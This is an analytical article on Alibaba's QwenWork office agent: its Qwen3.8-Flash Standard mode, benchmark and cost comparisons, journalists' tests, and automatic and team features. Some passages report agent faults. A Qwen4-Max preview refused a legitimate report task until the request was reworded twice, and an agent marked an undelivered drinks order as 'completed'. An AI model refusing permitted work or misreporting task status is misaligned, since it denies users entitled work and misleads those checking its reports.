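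### Claude Opus 4.6 and the independent evidence

When Flash came to QwenWork, Alibaba said that it outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问办公上线Qwen3.8-Flash及标准模式* (2026). Alibaba's own table for Flash-Next supports this. Flash-Next leads on 15 of the 16 tests that have scores for both models. Some margins are tiny, such as 91.7 to 91.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Opus 4.6 leads 40.0 to 35.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

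There is less independent evidence. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, but its *Claude Opus 4.6 Release* shows no current score for Opus 4.6. Older scores can't be compared with current ones because the firm keeps making the index harder. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1, according to the firm's *Qwen3.8 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*, and later only 20, according to its *Qwen3.8 27B*.

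Other comparisons are indirect. On version 4.1.1, Qwen3.8-27B beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same generation as Opus 4.6, by 52 to 48, and Flash-Next is stronger than Qwen3.8-27B on almost all of Alibaba's tests. On version 4.3, Flash-Next scored 40 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. Sonnet 5 came out four months after Opus 4.6 and was tested at its "high" setting, which may not show it at its best.

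The details of that second comparison suit an office agent. Flash-Next's biggest leads were in practical work:

- On GDPval-AA v2, which uses work tasks from 44 occupations, it had an Elo rating of 1,647 against 1,308. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means its work would win about seven comparisons in eight.
- On AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across online business software, it scored 56% against 32%.
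- On Terminal-Bench v4.0, which tests programming and command-line work, it scored 25% against 5%.

Flash-Next did worse on scientific programming and research-level physics. It was also less reliable when answering factual questions from memory, scoring −10 to Sonnet 5's −4 on a scale where negative numbers mean more wrong answers than right ones. An office worker who wants figures in a report would do better to give the model the source documents.

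Alibaba's statement is plausible, particularly for agent work, though no independent test compares Flash directly with Opus 4.6. Flash-Next's 1,647 on GDPval-AA isn't comparable to the 1,606 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for Opus 4.6 in February, because the ratings come from different versions of the test.

Alibaba was comparing its cheap model with Opus 4.6, which had been the best model six months earlier but was no longer a leading one. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) reported that the model took first place on the Intelligence Index in February. By July, Google had moved it to the archived models on its Android programming benchmark, according to Android Developers. Anthropic had since released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max was already slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on the index, at 58 to 57, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

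For someone who pays by the task, Flash is much cheaper than Opus 4.6, which costs $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The job that costs 0.375 yuan with Flash in Beijing would cost $2.65 with Opus 4.6. At the dollar prices that Artificial Analysis lists for Flash-Next, it would cost under 7 cents, a fortieth of the Opus 4.6 cost.

Flash-Next's output tokens cost about a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5's, but the savings per task are smaller because it uses so many tokens. On the index, it wrote 108,000 tokens per task, against 44,000 for Sonnet 5. Its average task cost $0.37, about a fifth of Sonnet 5's $1.79.

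Flash-Next was also slow, despite its name. Artificial Analysis measured 54 tokens a second for Flash-Next and 60 for Sonnet 5. Flash-Next also wrote more than twice as much, and took about 24 minutes per task, compared with about seven for Sonnet 5. Having few active parameters makes fast answers possible, but speed also depends on the provider's hardware and how many people share it.

Google released a competitor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 2 September. It scored 59 on the version of the index then in use and cost $0.58 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). That score was about level with that of the much larger Qwen3.8-Max. Even at a discount, Google charged five times as much as Alibaba for input tokens and eight times as much for output tokens.

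About two-thirds of Flash-Next's output in the index tests was reasoning. Developers can lower the reasoning effort, which shortens each reply. But Alibaba warns in the model card that on long agent tasks this can lead to more failures and retries, so the task may take longer and use more tokens overall.

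## The Standard mode: two modes in place of four tiers

On the evening of 26 August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash and added it to QwenWork in a new setting called Standard mode. All users could try it immediately. Alibaba promised that they would use fewer credits and get faster output, according to the announcement carried by 紫牛新闻.

Alibaba planned to replace the four tiers of early August with two modes: Standard for 95% of daily tasks, and Advanced for the complex 5%. Standard ran Qwen3.8-Flash, but Alibaba didn't name a model for Advanced in the announcement. The new Advanced mode might not be the same as the old Advanced tier, because the old tier had ranked below Flagship.

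紫牛新闻 reported that QwenWork would have "only" two modes, and 凤凰网科技 reported two without the "only", while *AI“打工搭子”又升级了！千问办公推出全新模式，Token消耗平均减少75%* (陈, 2026) said it would "mainly" offer two. "Mainly" was accurate, because *千问办公上线Qwen4、MiniMax等10款模型* (杨, 2026) lists three choices, Standard, Advanced and Qwen3.8-Max, before Alibaba added many more models in November.

In mid-September, a tester described the menu in 钛媒体's *千问说95%的办公任务标准模式就够了，实测结果有点微妙*. "Standard | Qwen3.8-Flash" was selected by default, at the top of the list and labeled "recommended". Advanced appeared below it, along with frontier models such as Qwen3.8-Max. People often keep a default, especially when they don't know how the alternatives differ, so the menu probably moved more work to Flash than the announcement did. The tester was amused that a company selling models had begun discouraging customers from always using its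 best one. The tester thought most people would still prefer a flagship model unless they were short of time or money.

### The office version of Qwen3.8-Flash

Standard mode runs a different version of Flash from the one developers rent. Alibaba's model team and the QwenWork team trained it further in planning several steps ahead, choosing tools and compressing context. They also sped up inference (running the trained model) and built a custom harness. Alibaba did not explain these changes in any detail, but the sales summary for eight shops, which took 36,200 tokens over five calls, shows how each could help.

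In that job, the model used one call to write a script that added up the sales and the next to check the total. A model that planned further ahead could have done both in one script, removing a call of 7,900 tokens, more than a fifth of the job's tokens.

Better tool choice could save even more. The model read the whole 4,000-token spreadsheet in four of the five calls. If it had picked a tool that returned only the column headings and the first few rows, about 400 tokens, it could still have written the script, and the job would have used 14,400 fewer tokens. A bad choice also adds tokens because correcting it takes another call, and late in this job each call sends about 8,000 tokens.

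Context compression shortens earlier material so that a long task still fits in the context window. It would do little for a job with five calls, but it can save many tokens in a longer one. Without compression, a job with 40 calls that starts with 3,000 tokens and adds 2,000 in each round uses 1.68 million input tokens. If the agent replaces the 40,000-token history of the first 20 rounds with a 4,000-token summary, the total falls by 40%, to about 1.01 million, including the call that writes the summary.

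The saving in money would be smaller because most of the removed tokens are repeated history, which providers bill at a discount. A summary can also lose a detail that matters later, such as one customer's exemption from a price rise. Training can help a model choose what to keep, but Alibaba published no measurements of what its office version loses.

Faster inference uses the same number of tokens but takes less time. A custom harness can also save time, for example by opening eight files at once. If each file takes five seconds to open, this takes five seconds instead of 40.

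Alibaba described the inference and harness work as raising "throughput", which can mean either the tokens per second one user receives or the total a server produces for all users. Serving more people at once raises the server's total but can slow each reply. Either kind of increase lowers Alibaba's costs, but users notice only when their own replies arrive faster.

Alibaba's benchmark scores are for Flash-Next, which is two versions removed from the model people use in Standard mode. The extra training probably helps with office work, but training a model for one kind of task can make it worse at others.

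### "95% of daily tasks"

Alibaba did not publish the tasks behind the 95% figure, how it chose them or what counted as completing one. The figure could be the share of tasks that Standard completed in a test. It could also be the share of requests in usage records that looked simple enough for Standard, which would not measure what the mode can do.

The figures of 95% for Standard and 5% for Advanced seem more likely to come from a rule of thumb or a sorting of requests than from a test. They add up to 100%, so they don't allow for tasks that neither mode can do, and a test of office agents would almost certainly include some.

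The 钛媒体 tester found Standard's work usable but open to improvement. Without a criterion for how much a person may have to fix afterwards, nobody can tell whether Alibaba would count such a result as complete.

Alibaba had recently been more cautious about its cheap tiers. Alibaba Cloud's *Model selection*, a guide to the Chinese edition of QoderWork, recommends that product's Standard tier for converting and renaming files, light editing, translation, template emails and quick questions. It recommends the top tier for research reports, long texts, detailed data analysis and work with many steps. People were asking QwenWork for these harder things in August. If the 95% figure is right, either most daily requests are much smaller than the ones journalists tried, or Flash can now do work for which Alibaba used to recommend its top tier. The second explanation is plausible, because Flash is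 a much better model than the cheap ones of a few months earlier.

Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* recommends Flash to developers who put cost first, but tells them to verify that the results meet their requirements. Office workers did not see this warning in the menu.

Even if the 95% figure is accurate, it is a share of tasks, and tasks differ in length. An office worker might have 95 tasks of five minutes each and five tasks of two hours each. The small tasks would take 475 minutes and the large ones 600. Standard could handle all the small tasks, 95% of the total, and still leave more than half of the working time to Advanced.

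### Twice the speed and a quarter of the tokens

The other two figures came from what Alibaba called tests in real office scenarios. Standard mode raised "single-task generation speed" (单任务生成速度) by about 100% and reduced token use by 75% on average.

Alibaba did not name the baseline. It might have been ordinary Flash in the old harness, Qwen3.8-Max, or one of the old tiers. Only a comparison with ordinary Flash would show what the office training and the new harness achieved. Qwen3.8-Max takes many steps on office tasks, so a large saving relative to it might mostly reflect that number of steps.

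The meaning of "speed" makes a big difference too. Suppose a job used to require 40,000 tokens of output, which the model wrote at 50 tokens a second:

| Case | Tokens written | Tokens per second | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40,000 | 50 | 800 seconds |
| After, if "speed" means tokens per second | 10,000 | 100 | 100 seconds |
| After, if "speed" means time for the whole task | 10,000 | Unknown | 400 seconds |

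The wording suggests tokens per second, since "generation" normally refers to the model's writing and Alibaba also promised faster token throughput. On that reading, the two improvements multiply, and the job would finish eight times as fast. Alibaba did not use that figure, though it would have made a far better headline than either figure alone. This is a reason to doubt that users would see anything close to it.

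If the whole task takes 400 seconds, the model can't be writing for all of it, because 10,000 tokens take 200 seconds at the old rate. The other 200 seconds would be spent on things like opening files, running scripts and waiting for websites. The old job would have needed time for these too, so a more realistic example allows 400 seconds for them in both the old and new jobs. The total then falls from 1,200 seconds to 600, and the model spends only 200 of those 600 writing. A faster model would save little more time on a job like that, so Alibaba would have to speed up the tools and the harness.

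The two figures are also consistent if the 75% reduction was almost entirely in input. Most of the tokens agents use are input, and in the sales summary the model wrote only 4% of the tokens. In that case, the model would still write 40,000 tokens, which would take 400 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Alibaba did not separate input from output.

That omission also makes it hard to convert the token saving into credits. Most of the tokens in Qwen Cloud's example of a 3.18-credit request were cached. Removing 75% of the request's tokens, all from the cached ones, would lower the price to about 2.4 credits, a saving of less than a quarter. Cutting all three kinds of token evenly would save the full 75%. Alibaba promised lower credit use in Standard mode but didn't give a number.

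An average can also hide a lot of variation. If three jobs save 90% and a fourth saves 30%, the average is 75%, but a person whose work resembles the fourth job will save far less than that. Alibaba also didn't report how many of the test tasks Standard finished, which matters because an agent that stops early uses very few tokens.

### Who gains from the cheaper model

陈 says users wait a little less and spend a little less, and argues that companies will use AI every day only if it is cheap and fast enough. If the full 75% saving applied to credit charges, a job that used to take 40 credits would take 10. The 2,000 credits in the individual standard plan would then cover 200 such jobs a month instead of 50.

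Some subscribers may have lost out, because the 26 August announcement did not mention any free use of Standard to replace the free Economy tier.

Credits are also only part of a job's cost, because someone has to check the result. Suppose Standard costs 10 credits and Advanced 40, or 0.39 and 1.56 yuan at the standard plan's price. A user tries Standard first and pays for Advanced only if Standard fails. If Advanced always succeeds, which is a generous assumption, then counting credits alone, trying Standard first saves money on average when Standard succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

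Now let s be the price of the Standard attempt, a the price of the Advanced one, c the cost of checking a result and p the chance that Standard succeeds. Trying Standard first is cheaper if:

s + c + (1 − p)(a + c) < a + c, or p > (s + c)/(a + c)

If checking takes ten minutes of a person's time, worth 10 yuan, p has to be above 10.39/11.56, or about 90%, so a mode that completes 95% of tasks qualifies but one that completes 85% does not. For work that needs careful checking, Standard's success rate therefore matters much more than its price in credits. The calculation also assumes that the user notices every failure, and an unnoticed mistake in a client report could cost far more than 40 credits.

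QoderWork users could change models in the middle of a task, and Alibaba Cloud suggested using the cheap tier to collect data, the top tier to analyse it and the cheap tier again to format the result. The same division would make sense with Standard and Advanced when the hard part of a job is short.

Alibaba saves computing power when work moves from its largest Qwen3.8 model to Flash-Next. The large model uses 95 billion parameters for each token, according to Vultr, a cloud company that hosts it, compared with about 6 billion for Flash-Next. Each token therefore needs roughly a sixteenth of the computation on the smaller model. The prices developers pay differ by a similar factor. Qwen3.8-Max costs $2 per million input tokens, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and Flash costs about 1 yuan.

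Moving 95% of tasks to Flash would save far less than 95% of the computing. Suppose the large model previously handled every task, and each complex task uses 20 times as many tokens as a simple one. Moving the 95 simple tasks in every hundred to Flash would then cut total computing by a little under half, because the five complex tasks would still run on the large model. The saving also depends on how many people were already using the cheaper tiers.

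Alibaba had good reason to save computing power in 2026. According to 象先志, chief executive Wu Yongming told investors in May that model and cloud prices would keep rising for one or two years because new servers had become much more expensive to install. The column also points out that QwenWork's calls to Alibaba's own models bring in no outside revenue. Revenue comes from people who buy credits and companies that pay for seats, so the tokens used for each job are a cost to Alibaba.

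When a job costs less to run, Alibaba can charge fewer credits for it or keep some of the saving as profit. Customers see only the credits, so they can't tell how much of the saving they receive. Alibaba also saves computing power when someone stays on Standard for a job that Advanced would have done better. But repeated attempts use computing power too, and a customer who has to redo the work may not renew, so Alibaba benefits from recommending Standard only if that mode usually gets the job right.

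## Tests of the Standard mode on office work

On 14 September 2026, 钛媒体 published a test of both QwenWork modes on the same job. The tester uploaded nine brokers' reports on Alibaba and asked for a Word document with the key figures, the brokers' main views and the points on which they disagreed. The tester then asked for the result to be turned into a single slide for a meeting.

This is harder than summarising nine news articles. Brokers repeat the same published results but draw different forecasts from them, so the agent has to tell repetition from disagreement. It also has to avoid mixing figures that cover different years or use different definitions. As a trap, the tester had also put the same report in two of the nine files under different names.

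### Nine brokers' reports in Standard and Advanced

Standard read all the files, noticed the duplicate and worked with the eight separate reports. After 10 minutes and 24 seconds it delivered a document with 69 paragraphs and two tables. The document was arranged by subject, with sections on Alibaba's results, its AI products and the brokers' opinions, so a reader could find the cloud revenue without going through eight PDFs. It gave a range of 91.8 to 128.4 billion yuan for the brokers' profit forecasts, with a warning that the brokers did not all define profit in the same way.

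The tester could quickly see from this what the brokers thought, but not why, because the document included little about the assumptions behind each forecast. The tester advised anyone quoting a figure to ask QwenWork for its source and then check the original report.

Standard made the slide in 3 minutes and 17 seconds. It had four large figures at the top, blocks on AI products and brokers' views below, and the sources at the bottom. The layout was tidy, but Standard had shrunk the text to fit one page when it should have left things out. Some of the text was so small that the tester had to lean in to read it on a computer, and suggested that people in a meeting room would be unable to read it.

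Advanced also found the duplicate. Its document began with a list of the reports, showing each one's broker, subject, date and rating, and then explained the disagreements in more detail. The brokerage Huatai had the highest forecast for Alibaba's adjusted net profit, nearly 40 billion yuan above Guosen's more conservative one. Advanced attributed the gap mainly to different assumptions about spending on Alibaba's AI laboratory and about profit margins in its cloud business. A manager can use that explanation, for example, to judge which assumption is more believable.

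Advanced took 10 minutes and 18 seconds to make the slide, about three times as long as Standard, partly because it checked its own work. In the first version, the title overlapped a box of explanatory text, and some orange lettering was hard to read on white. Advanced narrowed the title box, darkened the lettering, exported the slide as a picture and looked for overlaps and cut-off text. The finished slide had considerably more detail than Standard's. The tester complained that users can't edit a picture, although Advanced seems to have made it mainly to check the layout.

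Standard's work was probably good enough for someone who wanted to know what the brokers thought before a meeting, but it was not good enough for someone about to project the slide. Standard followed the literal instructions both times but missed the unstated requirement that people be able to read a slide from across a room.

Advanced's extra seven minutes also matter less than they seem. The user can do other work while an agent runs, but has to stop that work to cut and enlarge the text on a bad slide. If the repair takes more than a few minutes, Advanced may well be the better choice for that slide, depending on its cost in credits.

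These results are weak evidence about the 95% figure. The tester ran one job, once in each mode. On another attempt, Standard might have produced a readable slide, or Advanced might have skipped the layout check. The job was also harder than it looked, so Standard could produce a flawed result here and still handle 95% of ordinary requests. The tester also knew which mode had made each file, which can easily bias judgements of depth or polish.

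### A spreadsheet with 4,510 rows

DoNews' *WorkBuddy、豆包、千问、Kimi横评* (2026) describes an October test of four office agents: QwenWork, Tencent's WorkBuddy, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The testers gave each agent the same file and asked for a 2,000-character analysis and a visual report. The test used data that made wrong numbers easy to find, even in a well-organised document.

The file had 4,510 records of shops belonging to five drinks brands, from January to September 2026. A shop that was open throughout appeared nine times, once for each month, so only the September records showed how many shops a brand currently had.

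QwenWork got the monthly totals right but added the months together when it analysed locations. One brand had three airport shops, and QwenWork reported 27. Another had 83 shops in shopping centres, and QwenWork reported 700, a mistake that a check against the brand's total of 237 shops would have exposed.

The other three agents avoided this error but made different ones. The September data had 942 records for 940 shops, and only WorkBuddy removed the two duplicates. But WorkBuddy put about 60% of the largest brand's shops in shopping centres, when the correct share was 43.3%. Kimi reported no campus shops although there were two, and Doubao put a few shops in the wrong class of city. All four reports would have needed checking, but QwenWork's errors were the largest.

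QwenWork's 12 slides had a consistent look, but often used text where a chart would have been clearer.

DoNews does not say which mode was used. It may well have been Standard, which was the default a month earlier, but the result is firmer evidence about QwenWork than about Qwen3.8-Flash.

By contrast, QwenWork correctly added up 500 sales records by region in 骁云's trial in August. Adding rows worked there because every row was a separate sale, but it gives meaningless totals in the shop file. Users therefore can't infer much from a success with one spreadsheet about how QwenWork will handle the next, even if the two look alike. A sentence in the request, such as "each row is one shop in one month, so use only September", might have prevented the error, and a company could save that rule as a skill, but this helps only users who already understand the data.

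Some spreadsheet faults, such as error values, are easier to catch automatically. In 雷峰网's *阿里的 Qwen4-Max 能当我们的炒股搭子吗？* (2026), four Chinese models did the same financial analysis, and only Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's newer flagship, at its default setting, produced an Excel file that recalculated without error values. Checking for error values is a useful minimum for any spreadsheet test, but it would not have caught the mistake with the 27 airport shops, because a formula that adds the wrong rows doesn't return an error.

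### Coding and long jobs

The best evidence on coding concerns Qwen3.8-Flash outside QwenWork. *一次模型测评后，我开始重新理解WorkBuddy* (徐婷, 2026) describes two jobs, a report on the phone industry and a match-three puzzle game. The source material for the report contained deliberate errors, including figures attributed to the wrong company, wrong units and mixed-up dates.

徐婷's team wanted to run Flash in QwenWork's desktop program, but QwenWork replied that they could not choose the underlying model and that availability depended on the account, version and point of entry. They used a plain chat page on Alibaba's model platform instead. 钛媒体's tester had seen Flash named in the menu three weeks earlier, so the team and that tester may have had different versions.

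The results there were poor. Flash filled a section on new phones for 2026 with older models, such as Huawei's Pura 80, and got some of Huawei's financial figures wrong. For the game, it returned code that the testers had to copy into a file themselves. The game opened, but the scoring was stuck.

The testers then gave Flash the same jobs and material inside WorkBuddy, where it could search the web, handle files and run code. Flash began the report with a list of seven corrected errors, each checked against other sources, and labelled the sources by type. When the game's scoring failed, Flash read the error log, changed the code and tested it again. It eventually delivered a game that the testers found fairly enjoyable.

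The article favours WorkBuddy throughout, and each version of the jobs was run only once. But the explanation makes sense, because a model that can't run its code can't detect that the score is stuck. QwenWork can also run code, and the game it made for ifanr in August kept score properly, though it was using the much larger Qwen3.8-Max. The WorkBuddy result is therefore probably a better guide to Standard mode than the chat page result. Standard mode's office training and its own harness could still make its results better or worse than WorkBuddy's.

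QwenWork's waiting times have varied widely. 钛媒体's *耗时41分钟，千问办公押注了怎样的Agent未来？* (2026), published three days after the public test opened, reports that QwenWork took 41 minutes to produce a weekly industry report. 钛媒体's *千问办公换上Qwen4，WorkBuddy慌不慌？* (2026) describes a November test in which testers asked for a report on how a news story about Nvidia's chief executive might affect the company and the AI industry. QwenWork took almost two hours with Qwen3.8-Max and 11 minutes with a preview of Qwen4-Max, while WorkBuddy took 13 minutes. The preview first refused the job and started only after the testers had reworded the request twice. They found its report well organised but thinner than WorkBuddy's.

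The same testers also asked for a marketing campaign linking a snack brand to a popular television show. Qwen3.8-Max found that a rival brand had already signed one of the show's singers and planned around it. Its much faster successor, Qwen4-Max, missed this, proposed hiring the same singer, and listed the deal among the things to protect if the budget ran over. Measurements of speed or token use would not reveal the mistake, and a reader who did not follow entertainment news might not notice it in the plan either.

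These long jobs either ran on Alibaba's large models or predate Standard, so they aren't evidence of how Standard would have performed on them. But a faster default would understandably appeal to people who had waited two hours for a report.

Office work usually starts before all the facts are settled. DoNews' *千问办公2.0实测* (2026) tests this in a trial of the team features that Alibaba added in November. Testers gave QwenWork the planning tables from a past seminar, and it found mismatched meal-voucher figures and names that seemed to appear twice. A colleague then wrote that 100 drinks might arrive half an hour late and suggested that one person should receive them, though nobody had approved this. QwenWork created two tasks to confirm these points and left the schedule and duties unchanged. It did less well when another colleague took over, because an interface error stopped it from fetching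 the latest group messages.

There is little evidence of how many credits Standard uses. The credit counts that 智东西 and other testers published in the summer predate Standard, so they can't confirm that it saves credits. In October, DoNews found no published rule from any of the four suppliers for converting tokens into credits. Moonshot gave example prices, including about 0.03 yuan for recommending a rock song and 1.6 yuan for planning a week's road trip. These give some idea of scale but don't help much in estimating the price of a sales report. A QwenWork customer would learn more by running the same job in both modes and noting the credit balance before and after each run.

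### Alibaba's Work360 test

Alibaba's Qwen team built its own test of professional work, Work360, to simulate and classify complex tasks from many occupations, according to 杨 (2026), in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*. It covers 26 broad fields, divided into 182 subfields and 721 specialisms. 一水 (2026), in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*, also calls it an official test, so Alibaba both designs the test and reports its own models' scores.

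Qwen4-Max scored 52.69 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 47.74. 杨 and 一水 discuss launch figures for these large models, not for Qwen3.8-Flash, so the figures are no direct guide for users of Standard.

Work360 is also a poor match for the phrase "daily tasks", because its tasks are much larger than renaming files or drafting an email. Each one cost an average of 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max, a third of the monthly price of the individual standard plan. A model could therefore do badly on Work360 and still handle most of what an office worker asks for in a day.

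If the test gives each of its 721 specialisms equal weight, an unusual engineering job counts as much as a meeting summary. This is reasonable for measuring the range of a model's abilities, but an estimate of how often Standard succeeds for QwenWork's customers would have to give common requests more weight.

### How to test the 95% figure

Other researchers have built tests better suited to such an estimate. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) has 100 office tasks adapted from requests by people who do this work, with private information protected. Each task takes a person 2.32 hours on average. The test lists the human labour time and an approximate price for each task, so researchers can compare the cost of running a model with the cost of paying someone, and can give valuable tasks more weight.

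At 60 yuan an hour, the average task would cost about 139 yuan in wages. A difference of a few yuan between two modes is small by comparison, and whether the agent finishes the job matters far more.

*OSWorld2.0* (2026), the desktop test on which Flash-Next did badly, found that agents seldom failed at basic clicking or coding. Instead, they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification. QwenWork's 700 shops in shopping centres look like a case of skipped verification. At the seminar, QwenWork did well to ask for confirmation but then missed new information because of the interface error. A test of Standard should include tasks with a changed instruction or a missing fact, because complete requests that never change would not reveal these weaknesses.

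The tasks should come from a random sample of users' requests to QwenWork, which Alibaba has on record, with private data removed. The testers would have to decide which requests count as "daily" before running any of them. Otherwise, they could move every task that Standard fails into the complex 5%, and no test result could disprove the figure.

QwenWork's own advice is a rough guide to which tasks might suit each mode. 智东西's *终于！千问办公敞开大门，Kimi、GLM、DeepSeek都来了* (2026) reported that in November QwenWork suggested Qwen3.8-Flash and other cheap models for drafting text, extracting information and organising material, and stronger models for analysis and checking plans. This fits the test with the brokers' reports quite well, since Standard collected and arranged the material, while Advanced was better at explaining the disagreements. But the manager asked for one document, and a user can't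 always tell in advance how much analysis a document will need.

Testers also have to set the pass mark in advance. Standard's slide passes if the requirement is one page with the main figures, but fails if the slide must be ready to project without changes. For the shop file, a sensible rule is that every count must match the September records. For a report, testers could allow five minutes of corrections but no factual errors. The people marking the results should not know which mode produced them.

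The number of tasks determines how much anyone can conclude. The table shows 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result, assuming that the tasks are a random sample:

| Tasks tested | Tasks passed | Range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% to 100% |
| 20 | 19 | 75% to nearly 100% |
| 100 | 95 | 89% to 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 93% to 96% |

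Even a perfect slide from Standard would therefore have been almost no evidence of a 95% success rate. With 100 tasks, a tester could distinguish 95% from 80%, but not reliably from 90%. The difference between 90% and 95% matters to a customer because a 90% success rate means twice as many failures.

Testers should run each task several times, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeated runs show how dependable the agent is on that task, but testers still need a wider range of tasks, because good results on sales summaries don't show how well the agent handles contracts.

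Running such a test on 100 tasks, once in each mode, would cost about 195 yuan at the standard plan's price. This relies on the earlier guesses that an average job uses 10 credits in Standard and 40 in Advanced, for a total of 5,000 credits. Most of the expense would be in marking the 200 results, which would take one person more than 33 hours at ten minutes each.

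## Tasks that run without the user

When it launched QwenWork in August 2026, Alibaba promised "always-on agents" that would keep projects moving across time zones. The closest feature at the time was a menu of scheduled jobs that ifanr found in the desktop program.

In QoderWork, one of the products that went into QwenWork, a scheduled job opens a new conversation at a set time, runs the saved request and keeps the result for the user to read later, according to Qoder. The job has the same tools as an ordinary conversation, including the browser, skills and files on the computer.

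Running tasks on a schedule works well for a Monday report but badly for unpredictable events. If a shop runs out of a shoe at ten in the morning, a job that checks every evening detects it too late. A job that checks every ten minutes detects it quickly, but most of its runs are wasted. It makes more sense to start the agent when the shoe sells out. QwenWork gained event triggers in November. QoderWake, another product from the Qoder team, could already start tasks on an event or at the request of another program, as Qoder's *Automated Tasks* explains.

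The mobile app had debuted earlier, on 28 September, in the app store for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. According to 每经网's promotional text *鸿蒙首发！千问办公移动端上架鸿蒙应用市场，AI助手随身带* (2026), users could type a request, upload a photo of a paper document or speak through a recording device called QwenNote. The app let people assign work and check its progress away from their desks.

People seem to use phones more lightly than computers for this kind of work. In October, AI office products in China had over 110 million monthly users on phones and 82 million on computers, according to QuestMobile figures that 徐 and 周 cite. Phone users opened them about ten times a month on average, and computer users about 21 times.

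### How an automatic task works

Alibaba released QwenWork 2.0 on 9 November and called it the largest upgrade since the public test began. 财经网's *千问办公2.0发布，首个支持多人与Agent协作的Team Agent来了* (2026) carries the company's announcement. The new automatic tasks could start when a named person sent a message, when a message mentioned the user in a chosen group, or when an approval request arrived.

Alibaba's example is a regional manager who looks after several shops and keeps missing reports of shortages among hundreds of other messages. The task works like this:

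1. The manager subscribes to an event, here a mention of the manager's name in the shops' group chat.
2. The manager writes a rule: if someone mentions me and reports a shortage, read the inventory table and file a transfer request.
3. A shop assistant posts that a product has run out and mentions the manager. This starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the message together with the surrounding chat and looks up the stock in the inventory table.
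5. It enters the details of the transfer in a table.

Alibaba's description stops there. Somebody presumably still has to approve the transfer and send the goods, but the announcement doesn't say who.

Software can detect a mention without any AI, but deciding whether a message reports a shortage usually takes a language model. A model used for this has to read every message that mentions the manager, including those unrelated to shortages.

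While preparing a conference, 钛媒体's testers tried an automatic task. Whenever the colleague in charge of merchandise raised a question about materials in a DingTalk group, QwenWork was to reply "received" and then tell the tester what needed attention. QwenWork did both. Its reminder drew on the message and documents the testers had uploaded earlier, and listed the changes, affected tasks, risks and points to confirm. The tester had hoped the automatic reply would make them look diligent, but it showed QwenWork as the sender.

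The rule has to be set up as a task. DoNews' testers first told the agent in chat to report any later changes to their seminar plans, and it said it understood. A colleague then posted a change, but the agent did nothing until the testers asked. This is probably because a language model runs only when it is called. A promise in a chat is only text in the history, so nothing starts the model again unless the harness also stores a trigger.

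The testers then set up a scheduled job that checked for news every ten minutes. This time the agent reported a faulty microphone and a guest's broken slides without being asked. It linked the microphone fault to the two existing tasks it affected and did not assign anyone to fix it. When there was no news, the agent said so and repeated the open problems. But it listed a new delivery time for drinks under "completed", although people had only agreed on the time and the drinks had not arrived.

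### Cloud tasks and the user's own computer

Alibaba's announcement says that tasks run in the cloud and continue after the user switches off the computer. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布千问办公2.0* (2026) limits this to tasks that run purely in the cloud. 钛媒体 also writes that only some tasks continue.

In the shortage example, the chat and an online inventory table are both on remote servers, so the agent can do the whole job while the manager's laptop is closed. If the inventory is an Excel file on that laptop, the message can still arrive, but the agent can't open the file. It also can't click through programs installed on the laptop while it's closed.

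OpenAI divides scheduled tasks in ChatGPT the same way. Tasks on the web can use uploaded files and connected services but can't work directly in a folder on the user's computer. Tasks in the desktop app can work directly in a local folder as long as the computer stays on and the app keeps running.

QwenWork 2.0 also synchronises tasks, conversations and files between phone, computer and browser, and lets users operate their computer from a phone once they authorise it. This helps someone who has left a file at the office, but the computer must be on. For a company, the practical step is to first move the files an automatic task needs into an online document or table.

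### Shared workspaces and Xiao Q

In QwenWork 2.0, a team can create a shared workspace, invite colleagues and link it to several DingTalk groups, documents, tables and meeting transcripts. The workspace's agent is Xiao Q (小Q), which Alibaba calls a digital employee. Members can hold several conversations with it at once and assign tasks to it or to one another.

The technology site 量子位 tried this in its own newsroom and reported the results in *千问办公2.0卷向Team Agent，我们用它跑了一遍编辑部日常* (2026). Its journalists discuss story ideas in three groups, and the same story often comes up in more than one. The tester linked all three and asked Xiao Q which stories were under way, who was handling them and what was stuck. It returned a table that listed the group each item came from. It later separated the dates for the draft, the review and publication, and left unconfirmed dates open.

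Three practical limits came up in the tests:

- Xiao Q replied reliably only when someone mentioned it by name, as both 量子位 and DoNews found.
- DoNews' testers could not use shared workspaces with a personal account. They needed a company account.
- The material has to be in DingTalk or uploaded. DoNews' testers normally use WeChat at work and had to move their files and background information first.

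钛媒体's testers also had to switch from DingTalk to QwenWork's own page to give Xiao Q a task, so they kept moving between two windows.

Alibaba calls this the industry's first feature for several people working with an agent, but that is doubtful. Anthropic released a test version of Claude Tag for Slack in June, and it lets everyone in a channel give work to the same Claude, as 量子位 points out. Unlike Claude Tag, Alibaba's feature lets one workspace draw on many groups.

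Users can also select a paragraph, cell or slide in the agent's work, write comments and submit them together, and QwenWork changes the original file. Several people and agents can work on an online document at the same time. 钛媒体's testers had two colleagues criticise a slide deck in a group chat, and Xiao Q combined their remarks into four changes and made them.

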